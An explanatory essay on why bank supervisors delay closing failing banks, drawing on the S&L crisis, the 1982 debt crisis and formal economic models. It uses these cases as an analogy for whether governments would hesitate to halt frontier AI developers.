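# Regulatory Forbearance Toward Large Banks as an Analogy for AI Oversight

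## How a failing bank is closed, and what halting an AI developer would mean

Regulatory forbearance is a supervisor's choice not to use a power, or to delay using it, when the condition for using it appears to be met. A supervisor is an official body with continuing access to a firm's private information and the discretion to order changes. The best-known cases come from banking, where officials have knowingly left failing banks open, partly for fear that closing them would spread the damage. Governments may face a similar decision about frontier AI developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The bank cases raise the question of whether officials who could halt a leading AI company would also delay.

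When authorities close a failing bank, they take it from its owners and sell it, run it or wind it down. Halting an AI developer would mean issuing a binding government order to stop a training run, a release, a deployed model or the developer's whole operation. Closing a bank is easier to describe because it has decades of law and practice behind it.

### A bank that owes more than it owns

A bank takes deposits, which customers can withdraw at short notice, and lends much of the money out for years. Its assets are the loans it has made and the cash it keeps. Its liabilities are what it owes, mostly deposits. Its capital, the owners' stake, is its assets minus its liabilities. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, describes capital as a source of funding that can absorb losses because the bank does not have to repay it. The primer calls it misleading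 to speak of "holding" capital, as bankers often do, because the phrase suggests money set aside. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) explains that regulators set a minimum so that losses fall on the owners before they reach the public.

Whelan (2025), in *Liquidity and Solvency*, a set of university lecture notes, gives a bank small enough to follow line by line (amounts in euros):

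| Assets | | Liabilities and capital | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 50 | Deposits | 149 |
| Loans | 100 | Capital | 1 |
| Total | 150 | Total | 150 |

Suppose some borrowers default and the loans are now worth 98. The bank's assets total 148 and it still owes 149, so its capital is minus 1. It is insolvent, meaning it owes more than its assets are worth. But it has 50 in cash, enough to repay a third of its depositors immediately, and it can go on taking deposits and making loans.

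If the same bank instead has 2 in cash and 148 in good loans, it is solvent by 1. But if depositors ask for 10 on the same day, it cannot pay them, because its borrowers do not have to repay for years. This is illiquidity, a shortage of ready money in a bank whose assets would cover its debts if everyone waited. To raise the missing 8, the bank might have to sell loans worth 10 to a buyer who knows it needs cash urgently. It would lose 2 on the sale and its capital would be minus 1 again, so the shortage of cash would have made it insolvent. Doubts about a bank's capital can also cause a shortage of cash, by leading depositors to withdraw. SUERF's *Beyond the sum of its parts*, a European policy note on bank stability, gives Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse as recent examples of how the two problems are linked.

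Without deposit insurance, depositors at an insolvent bank have good reason to run, because those who withdraw late may not get all their money back. Insurance removes that reason. Congress created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in 1933, after more than 9,000 American banks had suspended operations in four years. It now insures deposits up to $250,000 per depositor, per bank and per category of account. Banks pay premiums into the fund that covers the losses, and the US government backs the fund. According to the FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook*, no depositor has lost insured money through a bank failure since the insurance began on 1 January 1934.

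Deposit insurance also removes a warning of insolvency. An ordinary company that cannot cover its debts tends to find out quickly, because lenders refuse it new money or take it to bankruptcy court. An insolvent bank can keep raising insured deposits, because its customers have the same guarantee as those of the soundest bank. *Financial Institution Insolvency and the Federal Response to the Regional Bank Failures* (Carpenter and Contino, 2023) explains that insured banks fall outside the US Bankruptcy Code and that neither a bank's creditors nor its managers have the authority to declare it insolvent. As long as the bank has cash, officials decide whether to close it.

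A failing bank's published accounts may not force regulators to close it either. In September 1981 the federal regulator of savings and loan associations (S&Ls, lenders that specialised in home mortgages) allowed troubled S&Ls to issue "income capital certificates". The S&Ls' own deposit insurer bought the certificates, which counted as capital. According to an FDIC chronology of the period, they made insolvent institutions appear solvent.

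The FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* counts 415 S&Ls that were insolvent by a stricter measure, tangible capital, but still open in 1982. There were 705 in 1985, more than a fifth of the industry, and 516 in 1989. These yearly totals do not show how long any one institution stayed open, but hundreds of insured, insolvent lenders were operating in every year from 1982 on.

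### Who closes a bank, and what happens on the day

In the United States, the power to close a bank belongs first to its chartering authority, the agency that licensed it. This is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal agency, for national banks and the state's banking department for state-chartered banks. According to the FDIC's handbook, a bank is usually closed when it is insolvent, cannot meet withdrawals, or has capital at a critically low level, which US rules set at 2 per cent of total assets. Whelan's bank, with capital of 1 against assets of 150, would be well below that level before any borrower defaulted.

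Beyond these three legal grounds, Carpenter and Contino list an "unsafe or unsound condition", the loss of deposit insurance and a conviction for money laundering, so a supervisor may close a bank that is still solvent. It may also act without notice or a hearing, and the courts have little power to interfere afterwards. If a state refuses to close a bank it chartered, the FDIC can do so, as can the Federal Reserve if the bank is a member of its system. Such overrides are rare, and the FDIC's *Bank Resolutions and Receiverships*, a chapter of its history of the 2008–2013 crisis, records that each agency used the power once in those years.

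Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025) argue in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* that discretion defines bank supervision. In their account, supervisors do more than check whether banks obey the rules. The rules are deliberately broad and vague, and within them supervisors negotiate with banks over risks that the government will end up bearing, because it has in effect guaranteed that the financial system will survive. Their discretion includes deciding to wait before acting.

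A planned closure starts weeks before the public hears of it. The chartering authority warns the FDIC, which sends staff to the bank to collect records of its deposits, loans and contracts. The FDIC puts this information in a secure online data room and invites healthy banks, under a confidentiality agreement, to submit sealed bids. It compares the bids with the estimated cost of liquidation and must by law choose the option that costs the insurance fund least. On the chosen day, the authority revokes the charter, closes the bank and appoints the FDIC as receiver, to take over the bank's property and settle its debts. The winning bidder then takes the deposits and assets it wants. The process generally takes 90 days or less when a bank is losing capital, and far less during a bank run.

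The FDIC most often handles a failing bank by selling it to a healthy one, which takes over the deposits and some or all of the assets. To attract a buyer, the FDIC may promise to cover part of the later losses on bad loans. If it needs more time to find a buyer, it can set up a bridge bank, a temporary national bank whose directors it appoints. A bridge bank may operate for two years, with up to three one-year extensions. If nobody bids, or no bid would cost the FDIC less than liquidation, it pays insured depositors directly, generally on the next business day, and sells off the assets. Uninsured depositors share in the proceeds ahead of other creditors, and shareholders come last.

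Silicon Valley Bank came close to using all three within about two weeks. California's regulator closed it on 10 March 2023. The FDIC, expecting a liquidation, first created a special bank to pay out insured deposits, but then moved all the deposits and nearly all the assets into a bridge bank, which opened the following Monday. Later that month First-Citizens Bank bought the deposits and about $72 billion of the assets at a discount. The estimated cost to the insurance fund was $20 billion. JPMorgan Chase acquired First Republic on 1 May, the day it failed.

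Larger failing banks have fewer potential buyers. The ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC posts sample docs to provide clarity into marketing, sale process* (2025) reports that the FDIC was revising its bidder criteria because it found them "too restrictive when it comes to large failures".

### How one bank's failure spreads

Supervisors who hesitate to close a bank often cite contagion, the spread of harm from one institution's failure to others. Banks lend to each other, so one bank's default causes losses at others. Depositors who see a bank fail over bad property loans may also suspect every bank with similar loans, because they cannot easily tell from outside which of them are in trouble. Farag and colleagues describe both effects, and add that a failure disrupts services that households and firms rely on, such as payments and credit.

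Hurried sales add to the damage. In the Great Depression, roughly 9,000 of about 25,000 American banks failed, nearly half of them in 1933. Barth and Prabha's *Resolving Too-Big-to-Fail Banks in the United States* describes depositors everywhere rushing to withdraw and banks selling assets at whatever price they could get. Banks that had been short of cash became insolvent, as in the small example above, but across the industry. Payments broke down and credit became scarce, which also hurt people who had never had an account at a failed bank.

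Insurance protects only deposits up to the limit, and the least-cost rule normally stops the FDIC from spending its fund to rescue the rest. Congress allowed an exception if the Treasury Secretary finds that following the rule would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. The Secretary must first consult the President and have the support of two-thirds of the boards of both the FDIC and the Federal Reserve. The FDIC may then spend more, and it later recovers any loss to the fund through a special charge on other banks. Officials used this exception in 2023 to guarantee every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which New York's regulator closed two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed. They made no such finding for First Republic. So a supervisor who fears contagion can close the bank instead of waiting, and the FDIC can pay to limit the spread, if enough senior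 officials agree over a weekend.

### The range of halts, from one training run to the whole company

Some people already advocate supervising AI companies the way governments supervise banks. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Wills proposes a law that would bar companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports, read internal documents and sit in on meetings. They would start with informal advice, but for serious risks they could delay a deployment, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

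Orders to halt could therefore differ enormously in reach:

| Order | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one training run | The computation that would produce a particular new model | Existing products, other research |
| Block a release | Outside access to a finished model | Further training, and the company's own use of the model unless the order covers it |
| Restrict some users | Access for certain customers, countries or purposes | Service to everyone else |
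| Withdraw a deployed model | A service that customers already use | Other models and new development |
| Suspend all operations | Training, research and every service | Only what the order exempts |

The second row does not show that a developer barred from selling a model may still use it for its own research, and outsiders would have no way of seeing this. One advantage of supervision, according to Wills, is that officials would learn about unreleased capabilities and about how developers use AI tools themselves. Withdrawal is also limited if the developer has already published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), because an order to the developer cannot recover the copies other people hold.

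Of the orders in the table, only the one in the last row resembles taking away a bank's charter. Delaying a product or demanding changes is closer to what supervisors do with banks that remain open, and Wills lists reviewing new products before launch among their ordinary powers. Forbearance could occur with any of these orders, but an official unwilling to suspend a whole company might still stop one run.

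Even a total suspension of an AI developer would differ from a bank closure, because the developer may be solvent. A closed bank is usually insolvent, so on an honest valuation its owners have already lost their stake, and officials are deciding who bears the loss. Halting a solvent developer would destroy value that still exists. Its owners would have much more to fight for, and officials would have to defend the order with a forecast of what a model might do. Bank supervisors argue about forecasts too, since the value of a loan depends on whether the borrower will repay, but they can usually reduce the argument to a sum of money and compare it with a threshold.

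A long suspension could also make a solvent developer insolvent, because it would still owe wages, debts and bills for computing power after its income stopped. It would then go through ordinary bankruptcy, since the special regime that Carpenter and Contino describe covers only insured banks and similar deposit-takers. No agency would have a list of approved bidders ready or the authority to open a bridge company.

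A sale would not solve the original problem either. A buyer with fresh capital makes an insolvent bank's deposits safe again, but a dangerous model would still be dangerous under a new owner. To avoid cutting off customers during a halt, officials would have to let the developer's older models run while the suspect one stayed off. Someone would need to have worked out beforehand whether the models can be separated this way.

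## What counts as forbearance

A regulator forbears when it has a power, has evidence that the condition for using it is met, and chooses to delay or decline. Whether the delay is wise is a separate question, though some official definitions make it part of the test. A *Glossary* of American bank-resolution terms, for example, limits "capital forbearance" to banks with adequate plans to restore their capital. Under that definition, a supervisor who leaves a hopeless bank open without any plan would not be forbearing, although critics of forbearance object to this kind of delay.

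Leniency also comes in degrees, and *Controlling Fiscal Costs of Banking Crises*, Honohan and Klingebiel's World Bank study of forty crises, describes three. In the most lenient, officials let banks stay open although they are widely known to be insolvent. In the middle one, officials leave severely undercapitalised banks under the same managers for a long time, perhaps more than a year. In the mildest, they relax other rules, such as how quickly a bank must record a loss, or ignore violations of them. They may also hurriedly let weak banks enter unfamiliar businesses in the hope of new profits.

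### Inaction that looks similar

A supervisor that lets a firm fail because it has no legal power to intervene is not forbearing. A shortage of money is harder to classify. In the 1980s the regulator of savings and loan associations could have closed any one insolvent association, but its insurance fund did not have the cash to liquidate all of them, which made up a large share of the industry. *Other Resolution Alternatives*, a chapter on the methods American authorities used in those years, attributes the fund's extensive forbearance to this shortage. Congress is then partly responsible, because it could have supplied more money. Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2019), in *Bank Capital Forbearance*, reach a similar view with a formal model in which fiscal costs and limited capacity make a supervisor less willing to carry out its threats.

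A supervisor who never notices bad loans has failed at the job but has not chosen to wait. A supervisor who avoids looking because an answer would require action is closer to forbearance, and Honohan and Klingebiel count turning a blind eye as forbearance. Honest uncertainty is a third case. The Toronto Centre's *Supervisory Responses to the Impact of Covid19 on Credit Quality* describes supervisors who had highly imperfect information about how long the downturn would last. If they gave banks more time because they expected a quick recovery, and the recovery came slowly, they would have been wrong about the economy without having ignored anything they knew.

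A bailout gives a firm public money or a public guarantee, while forbearance gives it time. Governments often combine them, and some schemes are hard to classify. From 1982 the FDIC bought "net worth certificates" from savings banks that rising interest rates had damaged. These were a counterpart to the S&Ls' income capital certificates. In a worked example from *Other Resolution Alternatives*, a bank has assets of 1,000 and liabilities of 1,050, so its capital is minus 50. The FDIC gives the bank a promissory note for 100 and receives a certificate for 100, which counts as capital. The bank now reports capital of plus 50, or 4.55 per cent of its assets, although no cash has changed hands and its loans are worth the same as before. Of the 29 savings banks that took part, 22 needed no further help and paid off their certificates. The other seven cost the FDIC about $480 million.

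Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, can cause forbearance. But a captured regulator may instead write weak rules and so have no need to forbear. And a regulator that has not been captured may still forbear by leaving a bank open because it fears a panic.

Forbearance also has an everyday meaning in lending. A lender grants mortgage forbearance when it lets a borrower pay less, or nothing, for a while. In 2009, for example, the FDIC encouraged banks that had acquired failed institutions to lower mortgage payments temporarily for people who had lost their jobs. A lender that does this gives up money it is owed, whereas a supervisor who forbears usually puts someone else's money at risk.

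### When waiting serves the public

A delay serves the public if depositors, taxpayers and the wider economy can expect to lose less from it than from prompt action, and the supervisor if its main benefit is to escape blame for earlier lapses or leave the problem to a successor. Economists have also modelled this second motive formally. The same decision can have both motives, and officials will naturally mention the public one, so the way they wait is better evidence of why they are waiting. *Other Resolution Alternatives* describes careful waiting as choosing well-managed institutions with a reasonable chance of survival, watching them closely, and ending the relief if they deteriorate past a point fixed beforehand.

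American authorities tried forbearance with farm banks in the 1980s. Farmers had borrowed against land whose price was rising, and when farm incomes and land prices fell, many could not repay. Banks foreclosed and sold the land, which pushed prices down further. The FDIC's Capital Forbearance Program exempted banks from the normal capital requirements if at least a quarter of their loans were to farming or energy businesses. A bank also needed capital of at least 4 per cent and had to show that its troubles came from the economy and not from its own management. The programme admitted 301 banks, of which 65 later failed. A smaller scheme let 33 banks spread their farm losses over seven years, and four of those failed.

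About four in five banks in the FDIC's programme survived, although most had been insolvent or close to it. But the FDIC had selected them for their good management, their assets averaged only about $43 million, and the farm crisis ended. No comparable group of banks faced prompt closure, so the survival rate cannot show how much the programme saved.

In the forty crises that Honohan and Klingebiel studied, governments spent an average of 12.8 per cent of national income on cleaning up their banks. They estimate that the average would have been about 1 per cent if governments had avoided five policies: forbearance, unlimited deposit guarantees, open-ended emergency lending, repeated injections of capital and bailouts of borrowers. That estimate is for all five together, so it does not measure the cost of forbearance alone. Governments may also be most lenient in the worst crises, which would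 make leniency look more expensive than it is. Honohan and Klingebiel try to correct for this by controlling for the severity of the economic shock.

Honohan (2007), in *Should Bank Supervisors in Developing Countries Exercise More or Less Forbearance?*, also defends some discretion, arguing that a "triggerhappy" approach to closure could cause a systemic collapse that officials might have avoided. He sees net benefits from occasional forbearance where regulation is sophisticated. He favors less forbearance in developing countries because their financial systems tend to have worse information, less interdependence and greater agency problems (more room for the people in charge to pursue their own interests). With poor information, a supervisor cannot easily tell which weak banks would recover. Where banks depend less on each other, closing one harms fewer others, so there is less to gain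 by waiting.

The right choice between forbearance and prompt closure also depends on a forecast of collateral values. *Forbearance and prompt corrective action* (2005), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, models banks that lend to entrepreneurs against collateral. If the collateral's value collapses, entrepreneurs can default and lose little. In the model, forbearance is better when such a collapse is unlikely, and prompt closure is better when it is likely enough.

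In *Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution*, Schilling (2023) argues that closing a bank too readily can cause the run it is meant to stop. In her model, the regulator announces how many withdrawals it will tolerate before it steps in. Depositors see this limit, receive imperfect information about the bank's assets, and decide whether to withdraw. Suppose 100 depositors have put in $1 each, and the assets would fetch only $80 in a hurried sale. If the regulator steps in after 10 withdrawals and sells everything, $70 remains for the other 90 depositors, or about 78 cents each. If it waits for 50 withdrawals, $30 remains for the other 50, or 60 cents each.

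Early intervention means that a small run, which a sound bank could have survived, now leads to a sale at a loss, even though intervening early seems better for depositors who stay, judging by these figures. Depositors who would have stayed know about this risk and withdraw first. Runs come mainly from fear of such a sale under a strict policy, and from the shrinking pool of assets under a very lax one. They are therefore least likely under a policy somewhere in between, and a very strict policy can leave a bank less stable than a promise never to intervene.

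The result holds only if insurance does not cover deposits in full, since fully insured depositors have no reason to rush to withdraw. Schilling assumes that the regulator keeps to its announcement, and she leaves out moral hazard, banks' tendency to take more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. Real supervisors often announce one policy and follow another, and bankers notice. Her regulator sets a lenient condition for stepping in and acts when that condition arises, so it is not forbearing in the sense used here. A supervisor who sets a strict condition and ignores it gets neither the stability of a lenient rule nor the discipline of a strict one.

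### The debt crisis of 1982

In August 1982 Mexico's finance minister told American officials that his country could no longer make the payments on its $80 billion foreign debt. By the end of the year about 40 countries were behind on their interest payments. American banks had lent heavily to what bankers then called less-developed countries, or LDCs. The eight largest banks held about $55 billion of these loans, a little over twice their combined capital and loss reserves (money a bank sets aside for expected losses), according to *The LDC Debt Crisis*, a chapter of the FDIC's history of the 1980s.

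Regulators saw the danger building in the 1970s and sent the banks' boards letters urging restraint. From 1979 examiners also commented on loans to countries in difficulty, but lending continued to grow quickly. Regulators had a rule that might have stopped it, which barred a national bank from lending more than 10 per cent of its capital to a single borrower. Several banks had lent more than that to the public bodies of Mexico or Brazil combined. In 1979 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervised these banks, ruled that each public body could count as a separate borrower if it had the means to service its own debt and the loan served its own business. The agency let the banks decide whether borrowers met these conditions, and the banks relied on statements from the borrowers and their governments. Had the agency treated each country as one borrower, almost all the largest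 banks would have broken the limit during the crisis.

At least one scholar, Wellons, has called this forbearance. The term is debatable because the supervisor reinterpreted the rule so that the banks complied with it, instead of ignoring evidence of a violation. A regulator may have good reasons to clarify a vague rule. But the new reading excused lending that appeared to break the old one, and the banks judged their own compliance, so Wellons's description seems fair.

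The decision after Mexico's announcement fits the definition more clearly. Everyone knew that the borrowers were not paying, and some European regulators required large reserves against the doubtful loans. American regulators could have done the same but chose not to. L. William Seidman, who later chaired the FDIC, wrote that seven or eight of the ten largest American banks might otherwise have been deemed insolvent. Because the losses stayed out of the accounts, the banks did not appear insolvent, and regulators did not formally have to decide whether to close them.

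Private lenders eventually forgave about 32 per cent of the debt covered by the Brady Plan, a debt relief scheme that the US Treasury Secretary proposed in 1989. By a rough calculation from the FDIC's figures, a loss of that share on all LDC loans in 1982 would have left the eight banks with capital and reserves of about 1.4 per cent of their assets, below the 2 per cent that US rules now treat as critical. The same calculation for the end of 1986 gives about 3.3 per cent. By then their LDC lending had stopped growing, while their capital had risen from $22 billion to $30 billion.

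Citicorp set aside $3.3 billion against its LDC loans in May 1987, and the other large banks soon followed. By 1989 their reserves equaled almost half the value of these loans. No large American bank failed because of LDC lending. Continental Illinois failed in 1984, but mainly because of loans to energy companies.

Seidman thought the regulators had chosen correctly, and contrasted their choice with the leniency shown to savings and loan associations, where he saw no plan for recovery. The large banks did have a plan, which was to negotiate with the borrowers, keep earning and build up capital. Regulators also raised capital standards while they were lenient about reserves, and in 1985 uniform requirements took effect for all commercial banks. But Seidman was hardly a neutral judge, since he had been an economic adviser to President Ford, whose administration told the banks that lending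 to these countries was beneficial and, in Seidman's words, "perhaps a patriotic duty".

The banks were also lucky to avoid a deep slump in their other business, which would have taken away the profits on which the plan relied. The eight earned more than $2.5 billion in every year from 1982 to 1986. Public money also helped. *Latin American Debt Crisis of the 1980s*, an essay by Sims and Romero on the Federal Reserve's history website, describes how the International Monetary Fund and other official bodies lent the debtor countries enough to pay their interest, though not the principal. This averted an immediate crisis but let the problem worsen. The debtor countries had high unemployment and steep falls in income per person, and permanent relief came only after 1989. Sims and Romero add that the leniency set a precedent that may have encouraged banks to take excessive risks in later decades.

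The 1982 decision still looks like good judgement, since making lenders report the losses would have cast doubt on most of the country's largest banks within weeks. The delay until 1987 is harder to defend, because at the end of 1986, more than four years after Mexico's announcement, reserves still covered only about 13 per cent of the loans.

### Applying the definition to AI

A government with no legal power to stop a training run cannot forbear when a developer begins a dangerous one. Its legislators may deserve blame for failing to create that power, and they may have failed because they feared the same economic damage that a supervisor would. The remedies differ, though, because legislation can supply a missing power but would not remove an official's reluctance to use it.

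Officials' powers may also be partial or uncertain. If they can block a model's release but cannot stop its developer from using it internally, they can exercise forbearance only over the release. If they must rely on a general law written for another purpose, the courts may not agree that it covers AI. An official who holds back because the government would probably lose in court is in a similar position to the insurance fund that could not afford to close its insolvent institutions.

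The evidence is likely to cause more argument. Suppose tests show that an unreleased model can help users do something dangerous, and officials disagree about whether the developer's safeguards would prevent it. If the supervisor honestly concludes that the safeguards are adequate and allows the release, it has made a judgement, which may be wrong. If it concludes that they are inadequate but allows the release anyway, because a halt would be expensive or unpopular, it is forbearing. An official who wants to wait can also always ask for another test. Outsiders would see the same release in both cases, so to tell them apart they would need to know what condition the supervisor had set beforehand and what its staff believed at the time.

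The events of 1979 suggest some warning signs of forbearance. Officials could keep a rule but change how they measure a danger just as a developer reaches the limit, or they could let the developer certify its own compliance. They could also keep sending letters urging caution while the activity grows.

Forbearance toward an AI developer might sometimes be right, for instance if a sudden halt would cut off a service that hospitals rely on and the developer could correct the fault within days. A long wait would be harder to justify by analogy with the 1982 debt crisis, after which the large banks' profits gradually covered their losses and so reduced the danger. An AI developer's earnings do not reduce the danger from its model's capabilities, and the developer may use them to train a more capable model.

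## Why supervisors delay

An official may leave an insolvent bank open even when closing it would reduce the public's expected losses, because the official and the public face different consequences. A small example with invented figures shows how this happens, and changing the figures leads to each of the main economic models of forbearance.

### A bank with assets of 96 and deposits of 100

Suppose a bank has assets of 96 and insured deposits of 100. If the supervisor closes it today and a buyer pays full value for the assets, the deposit insurer covers the shortfall of 4 and the owners get nothing.

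If the bank stays open, its owners gain only if its assets rise above 100. So they put its money into a risky venture that raises the assets to 102 half the time and cuts them to 84 the other half.

| | Assets | Owners receive | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure today | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| Venture succeeds | 102 | 2 | 0 |
| Venture fails | 84 | 0 | 16 |
| Average of the two outcomes | 93 | 1 | 8 |

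Waiting doubles the insurer's expected loss, from 4 to 8. The venture destroys 3 of the extra 4, because average assets fall from 96 to 93, and the owners gain the other 1. Economists call this gambling for resurrection, in which an insolvent or nearly insolvent firm takes long-shot risks because its owners keep the gains and others bear the losses. The owners would accept much worse odds, since even a one-in-ten chance of reaching 102 gives them an expected 0.2, which is better than nothing.

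Owners with more of their own money at stake would refuse the same venture, an equal chance of gaining 6 or losing 12. If a bank has assets of 110 and deposits of 100, its owners have 10 if they decline. If they accept, they have 16 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 8. The break-even point is capital of 6, so owners of a solvent bank with capital of 5 would also take the gamble. A supervisor who waits until capital reaches zero therefore acts too late to prevent such gambles.

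A supervisor that cared only about the insurer's money would close the bank, because closing now loses 4 and waiting loses 8. But suppose closure also brings blame from customers, politicians and people asking why nobody noticed earlier, and the supervisor minds this as much as a loss of 3. Suppose too that it bears only 60 per cent of any later loss, perhaps because there is a 40 per cent chance that someone else will be in charge by then. For the supervisor, closing now is then a loss of 7 (4 plus 3) and waiting is a loss of 4.8 (60 per cent of 8), so it waits.

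In this example, the supervisor delays only because it faces the blame and also bears reduced responsibility for later losses. If it faced the blame but bore full responsibility, it would compare 7 for closing the bank with 8 for waiting, and close it. If it bore 60 per cent of the responsibility but faced no blame, it would compare 4 with 4.8 and also close it. With the blame at 3, the supervisor closes the bank once it bears more than 87.5 per cent of later losses. With its share at 60 per cent, it closes the bank once the blame falls below 0.8.

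After waiting once, the supervisor finds it easier to wait again. Suppose the venture fails and the assets are now 84. Closing the bank costs the supervisor 16 plus 3, or 19. The owners now need a riskier venture, say one with a one-in-five chance of raising the assets to 102 and a four-in-five chance of reducing them to 72. The insurer's expected loss is now 22.4, but the supervisor's 60 per cent share is only about 13.4, so it leaves the bank open. Closing the bank at the start would have cost the insurer 4.

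Whether bearing only part of the losses makes an agency lenient depends on which losses it bears, according to a model by the economist Repullo presented in *Economics of Banking* (2023), a set of lecture slides. For example, a bank has deposits of 100 and would fetch 90 if liquidated today. If it continues, it ends up with 120 if its investment succeeds and nothing if it fails. Liquidating it, now or later, costs society a further 30. When all gains and losses are counted, the bank should stay open if its chance of success is above 60 per cent.

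Suppose a central bank bears half the cost of liquidation and has to lend the bank cash to meet withdrawals. If the loan is 5, the central bank will close the bank only when the chance of success is below 25 per cent. If the loan is 50, that threshold rises to about 77 per cent. A deposit insurer that bears half the cost would have a threshold of about 78 per cent, because it pays for failure and gets no share of success. The supervisor with the 60 per cent share leans towards waiting because it discounts later losses and counts today's in full.

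### Officials with careers to protect

The economist Edward Kane, writing about the savings and loan crisis in 1989, argued that officials could leave losses to their successors. Officials hold their posts for a few years, while a bank's losses may stay hidden for longer. Kasa and Spiegel (2008), in *The Role of Relative Performance in Bank Closure Decisions*, classify his explanation as regulatory malfeasance. In the example, officials who are certain to leave before the venture ends bear none of the later loss. They lose nothing by waiting and at least 4 by closing, so they wait even if nobody would blame them for closing.

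The public may also hold a government responsible for losses it never promised to cover. Ohio bailed out the Ohio Deposit Insurance Fund even though the state had not guaranteed it. *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance* (Morrison and White, 2013) recounts Kane's explanation that the public blamed the state for poor regulation. So a successor may inherit a bill larger than the government's legal obligations.

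The delay Kane describes can happen without contagion. It would disappear if officials had to answer for losses that emerged after they left, or if accounting rules exposed the losses while the officials were still in office.

*Self-Interested Bank Regulation* (1993), by the economists Boot and Thakor, considers a supervisor who wants to appear competent. The public cannot directly see how well the supervisor monitors banks, so it treats a closure as evidence of poor monitoring. If the supervisor waits, the bank may recover without the public learning that it was in trouble. The blame of 3 in the example could represent the damage a closure does to the supervisor's career. Morrison and White emphasise that the concern for reputation in this model is purely selfish, so the delay never serves the public.

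If the public already knew how skilled the supervisor was, a closure would reveal nothing new about it and this reason for delay would disappear. Another remedy would be to give the decision to an agency that had not supervised the bank and so had no record to defend. The FDIC's rarely used power to overrule a state regulator partly does this. The second agency would need its own source of information, because a supervisor protecting its reputation has little reason to pass on bad news.

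### Threats that banks do not believe

A supervisor with no career worries may still fail to carry out a threat to close a bank. *A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure* (Mailath and Mester, 1994) models a supervisor who wants banks to expect closure if they gamble, but would rather not close a bank once it has gambled. *Economics of Banking* gives a simplified version with two rounds. In each round, a bank invests deposits either safely or in a gamble. After the first investment, the supervisor sees the bank's choice and decides whether to close the bank before the second. Closure is costly and cannot undo the first investment.

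Suppose a bank holds deposits of 100 and, in each of two rounds, chooses between a safe investment that gains 5 and a gamble that gains 30 with a 70 per cent chance and otherwise loses everything. Closing the bank costs the supervisor 50, on top of any payments to depositors. If the bank believes that gambling will lead to closure, it expects to earn 21 by gambling at once and 24.5 by investing safely first and gambling in the second round, so it starts safely. The supervisor's expected cost is then 43.5.

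Now suppose the bank gambles at once anyway. Closing it would cost the supervisor 50 plus an expected 30 for depositors, or 80. Leaving it open would cost 72.9, given that it will gamble again, so the supervisor leaves it open. The bank's managers can do the same arithmetic, so they ignore the threat, gamble twice and expect to earn 29.4. The supervisor's cost is 72.9, but it could have been 43.5 if the bank had believed the threat.

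The supervisor in this model minimises its costs and does not consider its reputation. The cost of closing a bank could include contagion, but legal and administrative expenses would have the same effect. If closing cost less than about 35.5, the supervisor would close the bank after its first gamble instead of delaying. But a lower closing cost would not make the bank invest safely. At a cost of 30, the supervisor would also close a bank that had invested safely, because it would expect that bank to gamble in the last round. The bank would then gain nothing from caution unless the supervisor made a binding promise to spare careful banks.

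Kasa and Spiegel point out that the problem is milder when a supervisor expects to deal with banks indefinitely. It then has a reason to carry out its threats, because banks will remember if it does not. This kind of reputation discourages delay, unlike the reputation for good monitoring in Boot and Thakor's model. Closing a bank may make a supervisor look tough to other bankers but careless to the public, so how long it waits depends partly on whose opinion matters more to it. Laws that require a supervisor to act can also make its threats more believable, even if the laws contain generous exceptions.

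Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2022), in *Capital Forbearance in the Bank Recovery and Resolution Game*, consider many banks that are weak but may still survive. The supervisor asks each bank to raise more capital but cannot legally force the owners to provide it, and they have good reason to refuse. Suppose a bank has deposits of 100 and assets with a 90 per cent chance of reaching 120 and a 10 per cent chance of falling to 90. If the owners add 10, the bank cannot fail, but their expected payoff, after subtracting what they put in, falls from 18 to 17. The deposit insurer gains that 1 because it no longer faces a 10 per cent chance of covering a loss of 10.

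If the owners refuse, the supervisor can resolve the bank. In this model, that means the authorities put in the capital themselves and take a stake at a fair price, and the old owners lose control. If the owners value control at 3, resolution costs them 4 in all, against 1 for raising the capital voluntarily. They will comply only if they think the chance of resolution is greater than one in four. The assumption that owners dislike public capital has some support. Many American banks were eager to repay the capital they received in 2008, and researchers have interpreted this as a wish to escape the restrictions that came with it.

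A supervisor that resolves a weak bank immediately loses money, political support and reputation, and it loses more with each additional bank. Leaving weak banks alone risks failures later, and each additional failure also does more harm than the one before. The supervisor resolves banks until the loss from one more resolution would equal the future harm it prevents. Suppose there are 100 weak banks. The table compares two supervisors who differ only in how large they consider the loss from the first resolution (3 or 4). For both, the loss rises by 0.1 with each further resolution. Future harm starts at 1 for the first weak bank left alone and also rises by 0.1 for each one after it.

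| | Supervisor with lower costs | Supervisor with higher costs |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that raise capital themselves | 60 | 40 |
| Banks the supervisor resolves | 10 | 15 |
| Weak banks left as they are | 30 | 45 |

The more reluctant supervisor resolves more banks and tolerates more weak ones, because fewer banks take its requests to raise capital seriously. Martynova and colleagues compare this supervisor to an understaffed police force that has to make more arrests because it faces so many offences. So a large number of interventions does not prove that a supervisor is strict. If either supervisor could commit to resolving every bank that refused, all 100 would raise capital and it would not have to resolve any.

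The threat of resolution can fail if the supervisor has limited funds or staff. Suppose it can resolve at most ten banks and always uses that full capacity. If all 100 banks refuse to raise capital, each has only a one-in-ten chance of resolution, so refusing is the better choice. If only 20 refuse, the chance is one in two, and they would do better to comply. Each bank's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do, and if they all expect widespread refusal, none complies. Martynova and colleagues call this "too many to resolve". They suggest that the supervisor could threaten only a subset of banks. In this example, it could name ten banks and credibly threaten each of them.

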